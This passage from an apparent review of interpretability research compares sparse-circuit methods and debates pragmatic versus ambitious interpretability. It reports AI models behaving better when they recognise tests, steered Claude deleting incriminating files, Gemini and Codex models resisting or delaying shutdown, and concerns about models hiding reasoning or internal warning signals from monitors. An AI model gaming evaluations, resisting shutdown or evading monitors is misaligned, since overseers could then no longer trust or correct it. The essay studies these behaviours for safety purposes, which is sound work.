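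Drori then tested whether pruning could find a circuit for something the model had never learned. In one of the real tasks, the model had to continue "when mia was at the park," with "she", or with "he" if the name was male. In the nonsense version, the correct continuation was "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with more than 95% accuracy. The real task took about 10 nodes, so a circuit's size gives some evidence of whether the model learned the task, but 30 nodes is still very few.

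The circuits for real tasks also had problems. In the full model, one attention head attended from the end of the sentence to the name. In the pruned circuit, the same head attended equally to every token, and still worked because the remaining value nodes were active almost only on names. Other nodes changed roles too. One identified questions in the pruned circuit, but its activation in the full model didn't predict whether a sentence was a question.

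The most telling test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". A model can predict "him" by matching the pronoun to the first name, or by choosing the gender opposite to that of the second name. The pruning examples always paired a man with a woman, so both rules gave the right answer. The second rule always fails when both names have the same gender. The full model got 81% of those sentences right, so it can't have been relying on the second rule. Of Drori's 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, but many of the resulting circuits gave the correct pronoun in same-gender sentences a probability near zero.

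A normalisation step, which rescales activations to a standard size before the model makes its final prediction, may account for part of this. Pruning shrinks the activations, so the step magnifies the surviving nodes' contributions, and a weak push towards the right answer becomes a strong one. When Drori fixed the scale at its value in the full model, the circuits became much larger. They generalised better in one model but worse in another, so the normalisation step can't be the whole explanation.

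Drori's numbers don't carry over directly to OpenAI's circuits. Drori switched nodes off by setting them to zero, because this usually gave smaller circuits than setting them to their average, though one commenter had generally found the opposite. Drori later thought that averages might have been more faithful. With averages, the pronoun task would have needed about 100 nodes. Drori's models and tasks were different as well. OpenAI's bracket circuit also correctly predicted the full model's behaviour on new inputs, the kind of test that many of Drori's circuits failed. But OpenAI's team checked that circuit by hand, and didn't do the same for most of the circuits behind the 16-fold figure.

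Drori blames the pruning algorithm and draws no conclusion about whether sparse training is promising. It has not yet been tested whether sparse models would still have smaller circuits under a more faithful pruning method.

### Ablation with an adversary

As a remedy, a commenter on Drori's post who works on a related method suggested testing a circuit by removing random subsets of the nodes outside it, or by letting an adversary choose the subset that does the most damage. Pruning switches off all of these nodes at once, so the effects of important nodes can cancel out. If two discarded nodes add 4 and −4 to the score of the correct answer, removing both leaves the score unchanged and makes both look irrelevant, but removing only one shifts the score by 4. The adversary has to use the same subset for a whole batch of examples, because otherwise it could break even a faithful circuit by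 exploiting noise.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applies adversarial ablation to a dense model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The method splits each weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces. Training favours splits in which only a few pieces matter for any given input and the rest can be removed in any combination, including one chosen by the adversary, without changing the output much. This avoids training a sparse model from scratch. As a demonstration, the team used its understanding of the pieces to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions.

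### Reading one weight at a time

Another way round the pruning problem is to study single weights without pruning the model. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim did this in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), using ordinary text rather than a chosen task. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model propose up to 100 short rules describing those places. For one weight in OpenAI's model, the best rule was that the current word is "import" or "from".

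To score a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied, then only where it didn't. Suppose removing the weight everywhere raises the loss from 2.340 to 2.350. If restoring it where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.341, the rule accounts for 90% of the effect. If restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss only to 2.349, those places account for 10%. A rule had to account for at least 75% of the effect, leave at most 25% to the other places, and apply to no more than half of the text.

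| Model | Weights with a rule that passed on new text | Weights with a rule that passed reliably across ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Python model, sparse | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's story model, sparse | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's story model, dense | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

These percentages cover only nonzero weights. The paper's abstract gives a range of 12% to 31% for the sparse models, but the strictest test supports the lower figures in the right-hand column. The rates also varied by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules, although the four models stayed in the same order.

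This is independent evidence that sparse training itself makes a model more readable, which Drori's experiments had not settled. This readability is limited, however, because a rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes, and most weights in the sparse models had no reliable rule. Some of those weights may have roles that the rules couldn't express, since nearly all the rules were based only on a word and its immediate neighbours.

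### Sparse circuits from finished models

In August 2026, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) made the most direct attempt to avoid the compute needed for training. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, they replaced each weight matrix W of a trained model with a product of two sparse matrices, W ≈ AB. Each unit between A and B reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs, so researchers can switch it off like a node in one of OpenAI's circuits.

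Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and neuron matrices in GPT-2 small, leaving 26.77 million nonzero weights. After some further training, the resulting model had a loss of 3.44, against 3.45 for a model they had trained to be sparse from the start. Their method used 20.6 million tokens, compared with 2.9 billion for the sparse training, though the first figure excludes the text used to train GPT-2 itself. The two models' circuits were similar in size on two of four tasks. On the other two, removing the supposed circuit from the sparse-trained model did almost no harm to its performance, while removing the new method's circuits did harm performance. They also applied the method to the much larger Qwen3.5-27B, but replaced only one of its matrices.

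Faithfulness is still a concern. Yan and colleagues ranked units by their estimated effect on the task, which is a less aggressive search than OpenAI's pruning. But they set each discarded unit to its average over examples of the same task, which can leave useful information in place, and they did not let an adversary choose which units to remove.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still reports that sparsely trained models become hard to keep readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and that sparse training takes substantial extra computation.

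## Case reports and arguments for pragmatic interpretability, and the replies

Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up on complete reverse-engineering partly because readable models were too expensive. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues wrote that they saw no sign of such models becoming cheap enough for frontier use. Another obstacle was self-repair, in which other parts of a network often compensate when a researcher ablates one part, hiding what that part normally does. Meanwhile, models had begun to do things that researchers could previously only speculate about, such as recognising a test and behaving better because of it.

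### From a distant goal to a task for today

Nanda and colleagues recommend starting from a "North Star", an intermediate goal towards making artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well, such as stopping models from behaving differently when they are tested. Researchers can't yet experiment on the future models that matter most, so they turn the goal into a proxy task, such as suppressing this behaviour in a current model. A proxy task is good if success on it would convince the researchers that they had made progress towards the goal.

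Proxy tasks can also test understanding. Marks and colleagues fine-tuned a model to have a hidden goal, then challenged researchers who didn't know the goal to find it. Nanda and colleagues admire this experiment but call it far from perfect, because the researchers could search a dataset that included some of the documents used to teach the goal. A clever text search could therefore find the goal.

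Once it has a task, the team tries the simplest methods first: prompting, steering, probing, or reading the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers). It develops new methods only when these fail. Researchers can still explore openly, but with a time limit, which the team aims to keep to two weeks. They then look for a task that would confirm their findings. If they find none, they drop the project or try another approach.

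They call ambitious work one bet among several and don't ask researchers to stop doing it. They argue only that the next researcher to join the field would probably do more good with the pragmatic approach. However, they want everyone to judge ambitious work by what it achieves on tasks rather than by how accurately it reconstructs activations.

### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

Nanda and colleagues' main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had scored 0% on tests of misaligned behaviour, apparently because it recognised the tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Nanda and colleagues conclude that interpretability had repaired a broken safety test, using a direction from a single pair of prompts.

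Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports more mixed results. The researchers steered against each of 14 vectors at every token. Ten were latents from a sparse autoencoder, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four came from pairs of prompts, for example the activation at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario" minus the activation at the end of "The following is a real scenario".

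| Test | Unsteered model mentioned a test | Misaligned, unsteered | Misaligned, steered | Older model, Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 invented scenarios tempting the model to misbehave | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% | About 11% |
| 50 research sabotage scenarios | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

The 8% is therefore the highest result from any vector on one test. Most vectors gave between 1% and 5%, or nothing. Even the highest figure was below Sonnet 4's rate, so evaluation awareness explains only part of the newer model's improvement.

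As a control, the team steered with ten random latents of the same length, which produced no misaligned actions, so the strength of the steering alone is unlikely to explain the effect. But Anthropic acknowledges that the vectors may mix evaluation awareness with ethical behaviour. If a vector were the average of a "this is a test" direction and a "behave ethically" direction, subtracting it would weaken both, and the model would misbehave even if it still recognised the test. Anthropic considers this less likely because neither the prompts nor the texts that activate the latents refer to good or bad conduct. In one example, the steered model deleted incriminating files without reasoning about it first, and the researchers suggest that steering may simply have impaired its reasoning.

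One way to settle this is to study models whose response to tests is known in advance. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes a project that trained models to act differently when evaluated, for this purpose.

The system card is also weak evidence that simple vectors beat sparse autoencoders. In longer simulated conversations, two vectors each increased several kinds of bad behaviour, one of them the sparse autoencoder latent for "fake or suspicious content". The researchers gave all the latents the same length but left the prompt vectors at different lengths, so they did not compare the two methods at equal strength. They had also used the latents to find which concepts became more active during training.

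Later results make the lesson harder to generalise. In 2026, Rajamanoharan and others at Google DeepMind reported that Gemini sometimes behaves worse when it recognises a test. Shah and Farquhar (2026) write in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that Gemini took the test to be about strategic ability rather than alignment. Suppressing evaluation awareness in such a model could make it look safer. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being in a test much more often than its predecessors, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

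### A year of sparse autoencoders

The second case is the team's own work. For the first half of 2024, they tried to make sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately with the same number of active latents. They succeeded, but couldn't tell how much the smaller error mattered. Larger autoencoders kept finding new concepts in the error that smaller ones had left, so the remaining error was evidently not just noise.

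They learned more when they tried to use the autoencoders. They had expected a classifier built on a few meaningful latents to handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, but it mostly did not. Results on unlearning (removing particular knowledge from a model) were also poor. They mention one exception, a study by Nguyen and colleagues in which latents were better at detecting personal information, though not when the text was all in English.

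Sparse autoencoders did better when researchers didn't know what they were looking for. In a project on hallucination, Ferrando and Obeso came across latents that were active only for people or things the model could recall facts about, and others that were active only for unfamiliar ones. Steering with these latents could make a model invent an answer instead of saying "I don't know", or say "I don't know" in response to an easy question. OpenAI's discovery of the "toxic persona" latent is a similar success.

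This case supports the team's decision to put less effort into sparse autoencoders, and its view that reconstruction error is a poor guide to usefulness. The comparison with simpler methods is less settled. The AxBench paper found that simple baselines steer models better than sparse autoencoders do, but a later paper replied that sparse autoencoders can outperform those baselines. The dispute also led to a song, *Methodological disaster zone* (2026), with lyrics by an adviser of two of the AxBench researchers.

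### Shutdown resistance in Gemini

The third case needed no access to the model's internals. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, had reported that models sometimes sabotage a shutdown mechanism to finish a set of maths problems. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the model requests its third problem, it is told that requesting the next one will shut it down before it can submit its answers.

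The team ran each version 1,000 times and counted the model as compliant only if it asked for the next problem immediately. Saving its work first counted as a failure, so this measure is much stricter than Palisade's count of successful sabotage.

| Version | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance warning | 7% |
| Model told beforehand to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Model told that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
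| Same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the answers are in | 100% |

The investigators got their ideas for what to change from Gemini's chain of thought. When Gemini failed to comply, it wrote that it had to finish its task or save its progress. In 89% of the failures that followed an advance warning, it wondered whether the shutdown message was part of the real puzzle. One of the investigators compared its situation to an escape room, where a voice saying that the game will end if you take the key may be part of the game.

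The last row of the table is the best evidence against a strong survival drive. Telling a model that shutdown has priority might override such a drive without removing it, but a model that wanted to survive would still have a reason to resist after finishing its work. The clarified instructions also worked on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, in 500 runs each. Perfect scores don't rule out rare failures. A model that resisted 0.3% of the time would have about a 5% chance of never resisting in 1,000 runs.

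Palisade's own clarified instructions reduced resistance but did not eliminate it. Google DeepMind tried them and found them less effective than its own. Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models, which specialise in programming, occasionally resisted even under Google DeepMind's wording. Nanda and colleagues could not examine these models, but speculate that the models treat a script for shutting down the machine as a coding puzzle.

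One commenter thought the investigation had missed the main danger. The commenter argued that avoiding shutdown helps with almost any goal, so a capable model may work this out separately in each task, without any lasting wish to survive. An instruction can block this behaviour, but nobody can list every harmful shortcut in advance. One of the investigators replied that if a model reliably obeys limits written in plain language, developers can tell it to put those limits before its task. The investigator was more worried about goals that a model carries from one situation to another. The experiment cannot settle this disagreement because it tests only goals that the user supplied.

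### Telling scheming from confusion

The first use for interpretability in Google DeepMind's companion post is deciding whether a model meant harm. For example, a model might add a security hole to important monitoring code. Its developers should raise the alarm and look for the same problem elsewhere if the model was scheming, but just fix the error if it was confused. A model that schemes rarely and avoids detection may leave little evidence to distinguish the two.

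The team considers investigating one incident easier than proving a model safe, because the investigation only has to find enough evidence for one explanation, while a proof has to rule out every possible hidden motive. Such an investigation could also persuade people outside the company to act on a real warning.

The shutdown case was a first attempt at such an investigation. For longer chains of thought, Google DeepMind describes a way to find the sentences that affect the answer. Researchers have the model continue 100 times from just before a sentence and 100 times from just after it. If the model reaches the right answer 40 times in the first set and 75 times in the second, the sentence raised the model's chance of answering correctly by 35 percentage points.

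The companion post also proposes using interpretability to support other safety work. Probes can monitor a model with little extra compute because they reuse activations it has already computed. Model diffing can show researchers what safety training changed. Researchers can also use directions to influence training, as in concept ablation and preventative steering, but the team warns that such methods have to compete with simply collecting better data.

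### Curiosity first, tasks afterwards

The Sonnet 4.5 work began with curiosity rather than a proxy task. Jack Lindsey, who leads the five-person Anthropic team behind it, told Nanda and colleagues that the team wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Lindsey finds tasks useful for checking an insight at the end, but not for guiding the search. The Assistant Axis work began the same way, with a month or two spent exploring what the Assistant is.

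Lindsey's team had good reason not to aim at a higher misalignment score, because they could then have produced misbehaviour directly and learned nothing about evaluation awareness. Nanda and colleagues accept this approach for a team with unusually good judgement and early access to new models, where interesting discoveries are easier to make, but they expect most readers to need more structure. Still, their best-known example supports checking findings against a task more than choosing the task first.

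*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025), a response to the post given at a workshop, recounts the history of glassmaking in Venice and compares interpretability to Murano in the seventeenth century. Nanda and colleagues concede that undirected work may produce the largest breakthroughs, and say that members of their own team disagree about how much of it to do. They argue for a shift because they believe researchers' enjoyment of undirected work already leads them to do more of it than its value justifies. They do not count how many researchers do each kind of work, and admit that they find it hard to tell whether too many are pursuing ambitious reverse-engineering.

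### Gao's case for full understanding

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao argues that understanding stays useful longer than a method that happens to work. Future AI will probably differ greatly from current models, and someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to foresee when it will fail. Gao compares partial methods to fixing software by changing settings until the bug disappears.

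Gao also disputes that ambitious work lacks feedback. Researchers can replace a feature's activations with values predicted from its written explanation and see whether the model still performs well. They can also use causal scrubbing, the strict test that OpenAI's sparse circuits only partly passed. Every existing method scores zero on the strongest tests Gao knows of, so researchers use weaker ones and can measure progress by moving to stricter ones.

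As evidence of progress, Gao compares the sparse circuits with the 2022 circuit in GPT-2 small. That circuit has at least two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or at least 1,536 channels in total. The sparse models handle tasks of roughly similar difficulty with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao acknowledges that the comparison is not entirely fair, because the 2022 researchers had to explain an existing model, while OpenAI trained new ones to be readable. Drori's later tests also give reason to doubt that a small circuit always works as the full model does.

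In the main reply, a commenter questioned what full understanding would mean, since no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind. The commenter argued that answering one question at a time wouldn't avoid the problem, because the person would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer. If a strong but incomplete argument is enough, the commenter saw no reason not to call the work pragmatic. The commenter still wanted ambitious work to continue and thought much of it more likely to apply to very different future systems.

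Another commenter defended Gao by arguing that if developers train a model against a warning signal from its internals, the model may learn to hide the signal. A full explanation might help them correct the cause instead. This is a good reason to want full understanding, but it doesn't show that researchers can achieve it in time.

### Engineering or science

In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Richard Ngo, a researcher formerly at OpenAI, objected to how Nanda and colleagues choose projects. He argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before inventing them, so asking for a path to impact within ten years may discourage the most important discoveries.

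Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's AGI safety team, replied that most progress comes from incremental work. Shah expected methods such as monitoring chains of thought to reduce the risk of catastrophe substantially, even if nobody could know in advance that they would be enough.

Ngo then distinguished more clearly between engineering, which means making models safer with whatever works, and science, which means looking for principles that could explain intelligence and show beforehand that a solution will succeed. Ngo wanted more science and feared that pragmatic interpretability would drift from engineering into producing evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders. Shah pointed out that "engineering" in this sense includes much of what most people call science.

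Ngo and Shah ended up disagreeing about whether engineering helps on balance. Ngo doubted that its benefits reliably outweigh its harms, and considered interpretability one of the few areas of AI safety that seem robustly good. Shah thought that any area has at least a 10% chance of making things worse, but that engineering work as a whole greatly reduces the expected risk. The three cases can't settle this, because they show only that simple methods sometimes answer a question about a current model. They don't measure how much those answers reduce the risk from later models.

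Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, thought the change was overdue. He had left interpretability out of an earlier list of unsolved safety problems, and he blamed the field's long dominance on "genius worship", particularly of Chris Olah. One reply agreed that people overvalue theory compared with simple methods, but argued that a few individuals have a very large influence. Nanda and colleagues were less dismissive of the earlier work than Hendrycks, and credited it with useful tools and discoveries.

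### Training models to interpret models

In *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, Jacob Steinhardt says that the pragmatic approach pays too little attention to how a network combines simple parts into complex computations, and that full reverse-engineering is indirect and may be impossible. He proposes instead training an AI assistant on a task that requires knowledge of another model's internals, such as predicting what an intervention will do.

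Steinhardt's example is the Predictive Concept Decoder. An encoder reduces a model's activations to a short list of active concepts, and a decoder predicts the model's behaviour from that list alone. After training on a large amount of web text, the system learns to answer users' questions about the model. Every answer is based on a list that a person can inspect, and the system should improve with more data and computing power.

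A decoder can learn what usually follows from a concept and give a plausible answer that doesn't describe the computation that took place. Researchers therefore need to test decoders on questions with known answers. Nanda's 2026 posts include one such test for tools that translate activations into text, WorkspaceBench, which has 3,356 questions about the intermediate steps of models' computations.

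### When the proxy misleads

Proxy tasks can go wrong in a similar way. Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people try to maximise it. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a test full of such admissions but miss a model that deceives without writing them.

They advise researchers to keep looking for ways the task could diverge from the goal. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a 2026 review that broadly supports their approach, objects that this doesn't explain how anyone would notice when a task has stopped tracking its goal. The Gemini result shows how easily this could happen. If a team judged its steering by how much misbehaviour it exposed in Claude, that measure would be wrong for a model that behaves worse when it recognises a test.

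A commenter on the original post raised a related problem with favouring natural behaviour in current models. Researchers can sometimes extract a model's secrets by writing the start of its answer, such as "My secret plan is", and letting it continue, but this may work only because current models don't recognise the trick. The commenter proposed training models to recognise it and testing the method on those. Nanda preferred real behaviour where a good example exists, but accepted specially trained models for testing one specific prediction.

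### What the team has published since

The team's first major release after the post was Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), announced on 19 December. It provides sparse autoencoders for the open Gemma 3 models, along with transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input. In the announcement's demonstration, activating "pirate" features makes the model say it enjoys plundering for treasure. The release is consistent with the team's view that these tools are good for exploration, though they no longer take up most of its research.

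Shah and Farquhar report that the team has since helped add probes to Gemini's production systems to detect misuse. The team has also supervised further investigations of suspicious behaviour, which it calls "model forensics". Engels and colleagues built very simple AI agents that reliably find differences in behaviour between two models, and safety researchers at the company already use such agents to check the effects of their training methods. The probes are the clearest example of the pragmatic approach producing something in regular use, though they address misuse by people rather than scheming by a model.

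Shah and Farquhar now say that a key goal of the interpretability work is to prepare for models without a readable chain of thought. The shutdown investigation would have been much harder without one. DiffusionGemma, a recent Google DeepMind model, passes vectors as well as tokens between the many steps it takes to write a text, so part of its reasoning may never appear in words. Ordinary language models are also doing more reasoning without writing it down. According to one of Nanda's 2026 posts, OpenAI's Astra can carry out an estimated 7.2 successive arithmetic steps in a single pass through its layers, compared with 4.1 for the next-best models.
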